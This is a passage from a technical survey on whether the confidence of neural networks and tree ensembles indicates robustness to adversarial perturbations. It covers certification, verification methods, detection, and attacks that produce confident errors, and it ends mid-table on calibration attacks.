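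The proof uses conformal prediction. If the rule certifies a new image and one of the six changes flips its prediction, the inequality implies that √2 times the image's largest logit change is above the threshold. But if the new image comes from the same source as the other 1,000, this value is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,001 values. It can exceed the threshold only if it is among the 50 largest, which has a probability of 50/1,001, just under 5%.

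Kalita and Singh tested the rule in 84 runs on convolutional networks and transformers with a newly trained last layer. The table gives averages over the runs, except in the column for the worst run.

| β | Certified | Certified and flipped | Worst run | Accuracy if certified | Accuracy if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.6% | below 0.01% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
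| 0.10 | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

No run exceeded its error level, β, but β limits only the share of all images that are both certified and flipped, not the share of certified images that flip. With 23.2% of images certified at β = 0.05, the guarantee would hold even if a fifth of the certified images flipped. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the rule certified only 1.2% of images at that level, so the guarantee would have held even if all of them had flipped. The measured flips were far rarer, which is good evidence about these networks and these changes, but the proof doesn't guarantee such a low rate.

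The share of images certified varied widely, reaching 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Kalita and Singh also applied a threshold set on clean CIFAR-10 images to corrupted ones, and it certified less than 1% of them. None of the certified predictions flipped, but the proof did not apply, because the corrupted images came from a different source than those used to set the threshold.

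The rule covers only the six mild changes, and an attack of similar size can do far more damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 flipped 6.1% of the convolutional networks' CIFAR-10 predictions. In four other CIFAR-10 networks, an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 (about 0.016) succeeded 98% of the time. An attack searches for the direction that reduces the margin most, whereas noise moves the logits in no particular direction. Choosing a smaller β doesn't make the rule protect against attacks.

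Attacks also made confidence misleading. Kalita and Singh compared clean and attacked images on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. At an attack budget of 2/255, the AUROC was 0.37 for confidence and 0.83 for the stability score. At 8/255, the figures fell to 0.02 and 0.73. Mild changes can partly undo an attack, so the stability score could still help separate attacked images from clean ones. The shift in the network's last hidden features under the same six changes was a better signal, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94.

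An attacker who knows about the stability check can evade it, but fewer of the attacks then change the prediction. Kalita and Singh designed an attack that also tried to keep the prediction stable under the six changes. When the attack weighted stability heavily enough, the score's AUROC fell to 0.09 at a budget of 4/255, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the prediction. They tested only this one kind of adaptive attack.

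The stability score also beat the margin at finding errors in images with added noise, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. That advantage was hard to use, because a detector trained on both kinds of score, using clean images or images with other corruptions, gained almost nothing from stability on noisy images.

On the retinal scans, many predictions were stable but wrong. One network classified 62.9% of scans correctly, yet the mild changes left its predictions unchanged 91% of the time. This was partly because 47% of the training scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen (small deposits under the retina), while the test set had equal numbers of each class. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as its other answers. Correcting for the different class proportions removed about 40% of the average gap between accuracy and stability on these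 scans.

### Why a high correlation is not a guarantee

A rank correlation does not measure absolute distance. If every radius in a network shrank to a thousandth of its size while the margins stayed the same, τ would not change, but an attacker would need a perturbation only a thousandth as large.

Ngnawé and colleagues found that catching 95% of vulnerable CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 required a margin threshold of 1.20 for one network and 11.04 for another, even though both had high rank correlations (0.82 and 0.75). Every prediction with a confidence above 0.77 passes the first network's threshold, while no prediction with a confidence below 0.9998 passes the second's. A user has to attack or verify a sample of inputs to find the threshold for each network.

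A small sample of attacked images can be enough to estimate a network's accuracy under attack across a whole test set. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random images per network, chose the margin threshold that best matched the results, and used it to estimate accuracy for the whole set. The estimates were accurate for the networks with strong correlations and poor for the two without them.

The threshold still misses some vulnerable predictions. Suppose half of 10,000 predictions are vulnerable, and the threshold flags 95% of those and 20% of the robust ones. Then 4,250 predictions pass, and small perturbations can flip 250 of them, or about 6%. The threshold may be good enough for choosing which predictions to check first, but it would be a poor basis for acting on the rest without checking them.

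A correlation also gives every pair of inputs the same weight, but exceptions matter most among the most confident predictions, which users are least likely to check. Suppose a network ranks 10,000 images perfectly, except that the 100 with the widest margins have the 100 smallest radii, so the predictions that look safest are the easiest to flip. Only about 2% of pairs are in the wrong order, so τ is 0.96, higher than for any network in the experiment. If half of the images are vulnerable, the AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold can catch 95% of them without flagging any robust images. There is no evidence that real networks behave like this, but the scores in the experiment could not rule it out.

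### The missing measurements

Exact robustness radii for many confident predictions, from networks trained in different ways, would settle how far confidence can be trusted as a sign of robustness. For each network, researchers would sample predictions with confidence above a level such as 0.99, run a complete verifier on each, and report the share that can be flipped and the share left undecided at each perturbation size. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen predictions could be flipped, the true share would be below 0.1% with 95% certainty. If the share that can be flipped fell towards zero as confidence rose, whatever the training method, this would strongly support the view that confidence indicates robustness. If it fell in only some networks, users would need to measure each network separately.

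*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) gives a method close to this design. The method samples inputs from the data, records the confidence and radius of each, and bounds the probability that a prediction with a confidence of at least κ has a radius below ρ. The number of inputs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of features, because the method reduces each input to two numbers.

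For example, their formula requires a sample of about 6,800 inputs for 99% certainty at an error level of 1%. If no sampled input has both a confidence of at least κ and a radius below ρ, such inputs make up less than 1% of the data. In that case, if half of all predictions have a confidence of at least κ, less than 2% of that half have a radius below ρ. The same sample works for every combination of κ and ρ, so a user could plot how the guaranteed radius grows with confidence.

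The guarantee allows a small share of exceptions and applies to inputs drawn from the same source as the sample, not to inputs that an attacker selects. It also depends on how the user measures the radii. Blohm and colleagues allow a verifier or an attack, but if the user chooses an attack, the guarantee covers only the flips that the attack can find.

Researchers have already computed nearly exact radii for small networks. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) ran complete verifiers repeatedly with larger and smaller budgets to narrow down the radius of each correctly classified image. They tested 12 widely used MNIST networks, and networks with standard and adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. Adversarial training generally increased the radii. An image with a large radius in one network tended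 to have a large radius in others, though some images had a small radius in one network and a much larger one in another. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, verification took too long to give dependable results.

Bosman and colleagues don't list a comparison with confidence among their findings, but they have published their networks and data. Running each network once on each image would supply the missing confidences and show, at least for MNIST, whether any of the most confident predictions have very small radii.

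## How confident predictions of tree ensembles are flipped

A tree ensemble's score jumps whenever a feature crosses a threshold, so the distance from a confidently classified input to the decision boundary depends on where training placed the thresholds.

### Ten trees on one feature

For example, an ensemble could have ten trees that all test the same feature x, which ranges from 0 to 1, with thresholds at 0.500, 0.501 and so on up to 0.509. Each tree adds 0.5 to the score if x is at or above its threshold and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. The sigmoid of the score is the probability of the positive class. At x = 0.510, all ten trees add 0.5, so the score is 5 and the confidence is 0.993. The score falls by 1 for each threshold that x drops below.

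| x | Score | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5100 | 5 | positive | 0.993 |
| 0.5075 | 3 | positive | 0.953 |
| 0.5055 | 1 | positive | 0.731 |
| 0.5045 | 0 | tie | 0.500 |
| 0.5035 | −1 | negative | 0.731 |
| 0.4990 | −5 | negative | 0.993 |

The label flips just below 0.504, so a move of just over 0.006 is enough. A move of 0.011 gives the opposite label with the same confidence as the original prediction, 0.993.

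If the thresholds are instead spread out at 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.50, the score at x = 0.510 is still 5 and the confidence is still 0.993, but the label doesn't flip until x falls below 0.25. The robust radius is about 0.26, more than 40 times as large as before.

Confidence also doesn't show which inputs to the clustered ensemble are more robust. It is 0.993 at both x = 0.510 and x = 0.900, although the radius is 0.006 at the first and 0.396 at the second. All inputs above the highest threshold get the same score, however far they are from the boundary.

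A confidence threshold above which predictions are proved robust could help with the spread-out ensemble but not the clustered one. In the clustered ensemble, a perturbation of 0.011 can flip predictions even at 0.993, the ensemble's highest possible confidence, so no prediction would be above a safe threshold. In the spread-out ensemble, the same perturbation crosses at most one split and changes the score by at most 1, so it can't flip any prediction with a confidence above 0.731.

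Boosting can produce clusters like this. It adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors, and several trees may split the same feature at almost the same place.

### Finding the nearest flip

When an ensemble has many trees and features, nobody can find the radius by inspecting the thresholds. Kantchelian and colleagues compute it with a mixed-integer linear program, in which a solver minimises a quantity under linear constraints and some variables must be 0 or 1. Each threshold test has a variable for its result, and each leaf has a variable for whether the input reaches it. The constraints make tests on the same feature agree (an age below 30 is also below 40), allow the input to reach one leaf per tree, and tie each leaf to the tests on its path. A final constraint requires the values of the reached leaves to add up to a score for the other class. Given enough time, the solver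 finds the smallest change to the original input that satisfies these constraints, and the size of that change is the exact radius.

Chen and colleagues replace the solver with a geometric search. The tests on the path to a leaf limit each feature to a range, and these ranges form a box that contains every input reaching that leaf. An input can reach a given set of leaves, one from each tree, only if all their boxes share a point.

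If every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point, so checking pairs is enough. On a single feature, the range with the highest lower end overlaps the range with the lowest upper end, so the points between those two ends lie in every range. This holds for each feature separately, so the boxes share a point too. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a graph that links two leaves when their boxes overlap. Each combination of leaves that an input can reach is a clique, a set of leaves that are all linked to one another.

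Listing every clique takes too long for a large ensemble, so the program usually computes only a lower bound on the radius. To test a budget ε, it discards the leaves that a perturbation within ε can't reach. It then puts the trees into small groups, lists the possible combinations of remaining leaves in each group, and adds up the worst value from every group. No real input within ε can do worse than this total, which may combine conflicting leaves, such as one that requires an age below 30 and another that requires an age above 40. If the total still favours the original class, the prediction is robust. Otherwise the program can merge the groups further, and the answer becomes exact once all the trees are in one group.

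The table gives average ℓ∞ radii for ordinary boosted trees, with features scaled to between 0 and 1. The attack uses only the predicted labels, so extreme confidence can't affect its results.

| Data | Attack (upper bound) | Exact radius | Clique method (lower bound) | Time, exact | Time, clique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| MNIST | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.1 s |
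| Higgs (particle physics) | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| Webspam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |

For webspam, the attack overstated the average radius by a factor of about 35. The exact radii are very small, and on MNIST they average less than three steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The exact radii for MNIST and Higgs are averages over only 50 inputs because the solver was slow, and the other figures use 500.

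The clique method produces an altered input only if it runs to the end. Veritas, a tool introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020), can produce one sooner. It builds a combination of leaves one tree at a time. For each partial combination, it estimates the final score by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest value that each remaining tree could still contribute. This estimate is never too low, so if the search always extends the combination with the highest estimate, the first complete one it reaches has the highest possible score. If the user stops the search early, the highest remaining estimate is still an upper bound on the score. A variant that gives less weight to the remaining trees finds complete combinations sooner, and each of these yields an actual input.

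Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the clique method on an MNIST ensemble with 50 trees of depth 5 for each digit. They computed 1,260 radii, each for flipping the prediction for one image to one chosen digit. Veritas proved 99% of its radii optimal and found a better lower bound than the clique method in 15.5% of cases. It reached the clique method's bounds more than 1,000 times faster in 59% of the calculations.

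These methods handle several classes by comparing two at a time. When an attacker wants one particular class, each comparison can find an input where that class wins, even if no single input makes it beat all the others. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, give an example with three classes. One input receives scores of 15, 6 and 18 for classes 0, 1 and 2, so class 0 beats class 1. Another receives 16, 20 and 8, so class 0 beats class 2. But class 0 beats class 1 only for heights below 200 and class 2 only for heights of 200 or more, so the ensemble never predicts class 0.

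They tested about 136,000 such problems on seven datasets. On the six real datasets, the pairwise comparisons left 7% to 30% of cases unresolved for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for random forests. Their corrected version of Veritas, which tracks all the classes at once, resolved every case.

The ordinary robust radius doesn't have this problem. If any class outscores the original one within the budget, the prediction has changed, even if a third class scores highest. Comparing the original class with each other class in turn therefore gives the right answer.

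### Traffic signs, digits and a remark about confidence

Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, built VeriGB, which they describe as the first verifier for boosted trees. It translates the question into a logical formula for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a mixture of logical conditions and linear inequalities. The translation has four steps:

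1. For each leaf, VeriGB writes down the tests on its path and the leaf's value.
2. It joins the leaves of a tree with "or", because an input reaches exactly one of them.
3. It joins the trees with "and", adds up their values for each class, and defines the prediction as the class with the highest sum.
4. It requires every feature to be within ε of its original value and the predicted class to differ from the original one.

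Any values that satisfy the formula describe an altered input that flips the prediction. VeriGB saves time by removing leaves that no change within ε can reach and by checking the rival classes in parallel.

Einziger and colleagues applied VeriGB to MNIST digits and German traffic signs, using 20 training images from each class and a limit of ten minutes per image. In one traffic-sign model, changing each colour value by at most 3 on a scale of 256 changed the prediction from an 80 km/h speed limit to a 30 km/h limit. Another change of the same size changed a prediction from "turn left" to "ahead only". Across the traffic-sign models, VeriGB proved 78% to 88% of predictions robust and found changes that flipped 10% to 22%.

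The digit models were more fragile. The table shows results for changes of at most 1 step out of 256.

| Tree depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Flipped | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87.9% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 100 | 95.6% | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| 7 | 40 | 95.8% | 52% | 47.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 95.6% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 18 | 95.8% | 27.5% | 72.5% | 0% |
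| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The four models with an accuracy of about 96% differ greatly in robustness, and the ones with shallower trees are more robust. The solver ran out of time on 60% of the most accurate model's images, so that model's share of robust predictions could be anywhere from 15% to 75%.

One likely reason a single step in brightness could flip so many predictions is that the background of an MNIST image is almost entirely 0. If many trees test whether a background pixel is above 0, changing several such pixels from 0 to 1 crosses many thresholds at once, as in the clustered ensemble. This would also explain why larger budgets made little further difference. For the model with 20 trees of depth 10, VeriGB proved 39.5% of predictions robust at a budget of 1, and 25% at budgets of both 3 and 5.

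Einziger and colleagues conclude from their evaluation that confidence is not a good indication of robustness. In one example, their model correctly classified an image of the digit 1 with 95% confidence. After changes of at most 3 steps per pixel, the model classified it as a 7 with 90% confidence.

The example proves that high confidence doesn't guarantee robustness in that model. It also violates both versions of confidence-based global robustness for any threshold below 0.90, because the two predictions are both confident and contradict each other. But it is the paper's only evidence about confidence. Einziger and colleagues had the verifier's results for 200 digits and 860 traffic signs and could have compared the confidence of the robust predictions with that of the others, but they report no such comparison. Confident predictions might still be harder to flip on average, so their broader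 conclusion could be wrong about whether confidence helps rank predictions by robustness.

### The most confident ensemble was the easiest to flip

Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, compared XGBoost boosted trees, ordinary random forests, and GROOT, a kind of random forest that chooses its splits to withstand perturbations. They trained five models of each kind on different parts of each of eight two-class datasets. They then used Veritas to find the closest flip for each of 500 correctly classified test inputs per model. Veritas guaranteed that no closer flip existed, so these distances are exact.

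The table gives the median ℓ∞ distance, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Data | Features | XGBoost | Random forest | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 5 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| Spambase (email) | 57 | 0.0021 | 0.0026 | 0.05 |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 54 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Higgs | 33 | 0.0051 | 0.012 | 0.16 |
| Ijcnn1 | 22 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.32 |
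| MNIST, 2 or 4 | 784 | 0.032 | 0.0098 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or coat | 784 | 0.016 | 0.04 | 0.018 |
| Webspam | 254 | 0.0014 | 0.0041 | 0.083 |

Flipping XGBoost's predictions took the smallest perturbations on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was the digits dataset, where the random forest's median perturbation was less than a third of XGBoost's. Devos and colleagues also describe XGBoost as extremely confident, but they base this on example images of digits and clothing and don't report an average confidence for each kind of ensemble.

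Of the three kinds of ensemble compared, the most confident was usually the least robust, which is a reason not to choose a model by its confidence. But the comparison is weak evidence about how confidence relates to robustness among one model's predictions, because the three kinds calculate confidence differently. A forest's confidence can't be very high unless nearly all of its trees agree, while a few large leaf values can bring a boosted model's confidence close to 1.

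The closest flipped inputs usually had a probability near 0.5 because the search had moved them just far enough to cross the boundary, like the move of 0.006 in the ten-tree example. Devos and colleagues then allowed perturbations of up to two and five times the median distance. At five times the median, XGBoost was very confident in its wrong answers for the example images, even though many of the altered pixels were hard to see.

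For phoneme, they report average ambiguity, defined as 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of the positive class. This equals twice the gap between the model's confidence and 1. The average ambiguity was 0.017 for ordinary inputs (an average confidence of 0.992), 0.68 for the closest flips (0.66) and 0.008 for flips within five times the median distance (0.996). The model was therefore slightly more confident, on average, in its wrong answers within five times the median distance than in its answers to ordinary inputs.

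Five times the median can be a large change. On phoneme, it is 0.16 for XGBoost, about a sixth of each feature's range, and more than half the range for GROOT. On webspam, it is only 0.007 for XGBoost, but Devos and colleagues don't give average confidences for that dataset.

The phoneme figures also show that many confident predictions on real data are close to a boundary. If the average confidence is 0.9915, the average gap to 1 is 0.0085, so at most 17% of predictions can have a confidence below 0.95. Half of the predictions have a radius no larger than the median, which is 0.032 for XGBoost and 0.11 for GROOT. So at least 33% of predictions have both a radius this small and a confidence of 0.95 or more. This is approximate, because the confidences and radii come from different samples of the test data, and it's unclear from the paper which kind of ensemble the confidences describe.

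Confidence could be compared with robustness directly, without such a calculation. With 500 inputs, five models, eight datasets and three kinds of ensemble, the experiment produced about 60,000 exact radii. Running each model once on the original inputs would give the confidences to compare with these radii, which would show whether a tree ensemble's more confident predictions are also more robust. Devos and colleagues didn't report this comparison because they wanted to detect altered inputs.

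### Unusual combinations of leaves

The detector that Devos and colleagues propose in the 2022 paper uses the list of leaves that an input reaches, one per tree. Even a small ensemble allows far more combinations of leaves than any dataset contains. On a housing dataset with eight features and 20,600 examples, an ensemble of eight trees of depth at most 5 had 385,214 possible combinations. Devos and colleagues suspected that altered inputs reach combinations that no training example reached.

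The OC-score (for "output configuration") measures how unusual an input's combination of leaves is. The detector compares a new input with each correctly classified training example of the predicted class and counts the trees that send the two to different leaves. The smallest count is the score. A high score suggests that someone has altered the input.

Devos and colleagues mixed 500 altered inputs with up to 2,500 ordinary ones and ranked them by OC-score, ambiguity and three other measures. Ambiguity detected the altered inputs well on every dataset when the perturbations were smallest, as expected for inputs so near the decision boundary. It generally did worse with larger perturbations, but still worked for the two kinds of forest on the digits and ijcnn1 datasets. On phoneme, its AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning it tended to rank the altered inputs as safer than the ordinary ones. The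 OC-score was the best measure overall, and its performance stayed stable as the perturbations grew.

Very different sets of leaves can add up to the same score, so the leaf pattern contains information that the confidence lacks. In another test, adversarial changes sent inputs to different leaves in many more trees than random changes of the same size did.

A flip doesn't always produce an unusual pattern of leaves, however. In the clustered ten-tree ensemble, moving x from 0.510 to 0.499 changes the leaf in all ten trees. But every ordinary input below 0.500 reaches the same ten leaves as the altered input, which would therefore have an OC-score of 0. The detector also needs a cut-off, which Devos and colleagues say may be difficult to choose. They didn't test the detector against attackers who try to keep the score low.

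### Searching for confident contradictions

All these methods start from a given input. Other researchers search the whole input space for two similar inputs that receive different labels. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (2025), Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues look for pairs that differ only in a chosen set of features and receive opposite labels, both with high confidence. Their conference slides show two 25-year-old male loan applicants, one who spends 55,000 and one who spends 50,000. The model confidently accepts one and confidently rejects the other.

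The search resembles the one Chen, Liao and colleagues used to train security classifiers, except that both predictions must be confident. If the chosen features can change only within a budget and the solver proves that no such pair of inputs exists, the ensemble satisfies the symmetric version of confidence-based global robustness for those features.

Ahmad and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard. They translate it into linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, with one copy of the ensemble for each input. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (2026) that it remains NP-hard even if every tree has a single split, as in the ten-tree example. In such an ensemble, each feature contributes its own amount to the score. Solving the problem requires finding values for the unchanged features that bring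 the total to a point where the chosen features can move it far enough in both directions. This is like picking numbers from a list to reach a given sum, a well-known hard problem.

Varshney and colleagues used a mixed-integer program to run their search on ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. Their method is the first of this kind to handle more than two classes.

A single pair proves that a contradiction exists but doesn't show how common contradictions are. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a tool called XCount. An ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and every input in a box receives the same score. XCount counts the boxes that have at least one partner. A partner is another box with the same values for the unchanged features, at most a set number of thresholds away, whose score differs by more than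 a chosen gap.

Naik and colleagues illustrate this with two trees and two features. Two thresholds divide each feature into three ranges, giving nine boxes. Two neighbouring boxes, separated by one threshold, have scores of −15 and 70. If the gap is 80 and the input may cross one threshold, these are the only sensitive boxes.

For larger ensembles, XCount splits the problem into one part for each pair of settings of the changed features. A box can have partners in several parts, so adding up the counts would count some boxes more than once. To avoid this, XCount keeps a random sample of sensitive boxes. Before sampling from each new part, it removes any boxes that the new part also contains. It then scales up the size of the final sample to estimate the total. In the tests, the estimate was within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%.

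The test problems came from ten datasets and used ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. With a 30-minute limit, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems, and the best alternative solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems when ensembles had more than about 400 thresholds. In a separate experiment on income data, Naik and colleagues trained models with different penalties on complexity. Models with higher penalties had fewer sensitive boxes and nearly the same accuracy.

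XCount requires only a gap between the scores, so these counts include cases where no confident prediction flips. Most of the tests used a gap of 2. With that gap, scores of 3 and 5.1 count even though they give the same label. Scores of −1.05 and 1.05 also count, and they give opposite labels with a confidence of only 0.74. Each box counts equally, whether it contains thousands of real inputs or none. The counts can be useful for comparing two versions of a model, but they don't give the probability that a confident prediction will flip.

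### Labels that flip and flip back

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for a more specific fault, because some flips are legitimate. If a university admits students with grades above 8.65, someone with 8.64 and someone with 8.66 should receive different answers. But a single cut-off can't explain why a model would reject grades of 8.6 and 8.7 and accept 8.65.

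A glitch consists of three inputs that differ in only one feature. The outer two receive one label and the middle one receives the other. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps in the output, divided by the distance between the outer inputs. Chandra and colleagues search for glitches with a mixed-integer program containing three copies of the ensemble, and they prove that the problem is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4.

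They found glitches in almost every model they examined. In two models for ijcnn1, 12 of the 22 features had at least one. The search took an average of 29 seconds per feature in one model and 4 seconds in the other. An SMT solver of the kind that VeriGB uses couldn't give an answer for any feature in either model within 5,000 seconds.

One glitch was in a model that estimates whether a breast lump is malignant. Its "mean concave points" feature measures dents in cell outlines, and more dents usually suggest cancer. With the other features fixed at certain values, the estimated risk dropped sharply and then rose again as this feature increased slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

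The definition of a glitch doesn't require any of the three predictions to be confident, and Chandra and colleagues don't report how often they were. Glitches are therefore evidence that tree ensembles' labels can be erratic over short distances, but not that this happens even when the ensembles are confident.

### Whether the pairs resemble real data

A solver that searches the whole input space can return combinations of feature values that no real applicant or patient would have. Varshney and colleagues report that earlier searches often returned pairs far from the training data, which makes them hard to interpret and of limited practical use. Their method restricts the search to inputs close to the dataset. The breast cancer example may have the same problem. The oncologists judged the model's behaviour to be wrong, but this doesn't establish that a patient could have that combination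 of values.

The searches by Einziger and colleagues and by Devos and colleagues start from real inputs, so the original prediction is one that the model would make in use, and only the altered input is artificial. These searches are therefore better evidence that ordinary confident predictions can flip.

Chandra and colleagues checked flips against the training data. For 2,200 test inputs from ijcnn1, the clique method found 258 violations of robustness within a distance of 0.004. In 35 cases, training examples with both labels lay within that distance, so a boundary there was reasonable. In 137 cases, all the nearby training examples had the same label, so the data did not justify a boundary. The other 86 had too few training examples nearby to judge. There were only 34 glitches around the same inputs.

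For ijcnn1, then, at least half of the reported violations occurred where the training data didn't support a change of label. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they haven't tested this.

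## Does confidence give warning once an input has been attacked?

The earlier sections covered whether someone could flip the prediction on an ordinary input. In use, a model may also receive inputs that an attacker has already altered. If the model were unsure about these inputs, an operator could catch them by sending every prediction with confidence below 0.9 to a person.

Low confidence can give warning of an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, because the input is then right next to the decision boundary, where a neural network's confidence is about 0.5 or lower. But an attacker allowed a larger perturbation can move the input further past the boundary. In the two-class linear classifier with a weight vector of length 10, a prediction with 0.99 confidence has a robust radius of 0.46. Confidence in the wrong class is 0.60 after a perturbation of size 0.50 in the worst direction,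 0.80 after one of size 0.60, and 0.99 after one of size 0.92. In a linear model, an error as confident as the original prediction therefore takes a perturbation of twice the robust radius. If a perturbation the size of the radius is far too small for a person to notice, one twice as large may be too.

*AEGIS* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on vision sensors, notes that early detectors relied on attacks lowering confidence, and that attackers adapted by keeping it high. In tests by Devos and colleagues on tree ensembles and by Kalita and Singh on neural networks, confidence was sometimes higher on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones.

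### Standard and adversarial training compared

Adversarial training may restore some of the warning. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with networks of the same architectures that had standard training. Most of the networks classified CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images. The attacks were projected gradient descent, which needs access to the network's weights, and Squares, a black-box attack that uses only the network's outputs and tries random changes until the label flips.

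When attacked with projected gradient descent, the standard networks were on average more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones. This comparison is weak evidence because few of their predictions were still right, but their confidence also failed to separate errors on attacked images from correct predictions on clean images. In adversarially trained networks, confidence separated right from wrong predictions on attacked images and could also be used to detect the attacks.

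The black-box attack was an exception. Confidence revealed errors about as well in standard networks as in adversarially trained ones, and the standard networks were at least as accurate. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained networks overfit to the gradient-based attacks used in their training. Another possible explanation is that the black-box attack stops when the label flips, so it tends to leave images close to the decision boundary, where any network has low confidence.

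Adversarial training made networks less confident in their errors, but it didn't necessarily make them better calibrated. Grabinski and colleagues report an average calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for standard networks and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones. The first figure is implausible, because a network that is right and confident about most images can't have an average gap of 67 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, found the opposite on CIFAR-10, with an error of 3.1 points after standard training and 20.7 after adversarial training.

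### Attackers who aim for confident errors

Projected gradient descent usually lowers the probability of the correct class rather than maximizing the probability of a particular wrong class. An attacker who knows that the operator rejects low-confidence predictions would instead search for a perturbation that produces a wrong prediction with high confidence.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) tested networks against such attackers in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. They set each network's confidence threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified clean images. They then ran seven kinds of attack, most of which tried to maximize the network's confidence in any wrong class, and kept the most confident error for each image.

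The table gives the error rate among images that the attacks could get past the threshold. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. For MNIST, the ℓ∞ training budget was 0.3, the larger ℓ∞ budget was 0.4, and the ℓ2 budget was 3. For the other two datasets, they were 0.03, 0.06, and 2, respectively.

| Images | Training | Training budget | Larger budget | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
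| MNIST | Adversarial | 1.7% | 100% | 81.5% |
| MNIST | Confidence-calibrated | 7.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| SVHN | Standard | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% |
| SVHN | Confidence-calibrated | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence-calibrated | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

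For standard networks, the confidence threshold gave no protection at these budgets. Adversarial training helped within the budget used in training, but much less beyond it. Stutz and colleagues suggest this is because the method requires high confidence in the correct class everywhere within the budget but sets no requirement outside it. A network can meet this requirement and still be confident in a wrong class just beyond the budget.

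Their own method trains the network to become unsure as an attack alters an image. For a perturbation of size d within the budget ε, the training target gives the correct class a weight of

λ = (1 − d/ε)¹⁰

and spreads the rest equally over all the classes. The weight is 0.35 at a tenth of the budget and 0.001 at half of it, so the target is almost uniform well before the perturbation reaches ε. The hope is that the network will stay unsure beyond ε. On MNIST and SVHN it often did, and on CIFAR-10 it did so for ℓ2 attacks but not for larger ℓ∞ ones.

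These error rates are lower limits, because a better search might find additional confident errors. On SVHN, the most successful single run against the confidence-calibrated network reached an error rate of 23.6%, while all 84 runs together reached 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Counting only the strongest run against each network would have put the confidence-calibrated network's advantage at 28.5 percentage points instead of 16.9.

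Robust training therefore restores the warning mainly against attackers who don't aim for high confidence, or who stay within the perturbation limit used in training. Even within that limit, the five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks compared had error rates of 44% to 63% against attackers who aimed for high confidence. At twice the limit, the rates were 81% to 94%.

### Changing the confidence and keeping the class

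An attacker can also change the confidence without changing the predicted class. This matters wherever someone acts on the confidence itself. For example, a lender might set interest rates by the predicted risk of default, and an attacker could change the rate without affecting the decision to lend.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested four versions of the attack in *Calibration Attacks*. The first lowers confidence and the second raises it. The third lowers it for correct predictions and raises it for wrong ones, which requires knowing the right answers. The fourth moves each confidence towards a random target. The table gives results for black-box attacks on two CIFAR-100 networks, a convolutional ResNet-50 (88.1% accuracy) and a vision transformer (93.5% accuracy). Calibration errors are in percentage points.

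| Attack | ResNet: average confidence | ResNet: calibration error | Transformer: average confidence | Transformer: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 5.2 | 88.2% | 6.4 |
| Lower | 46.5% | 54.0 | 40.4% | 57.2 |
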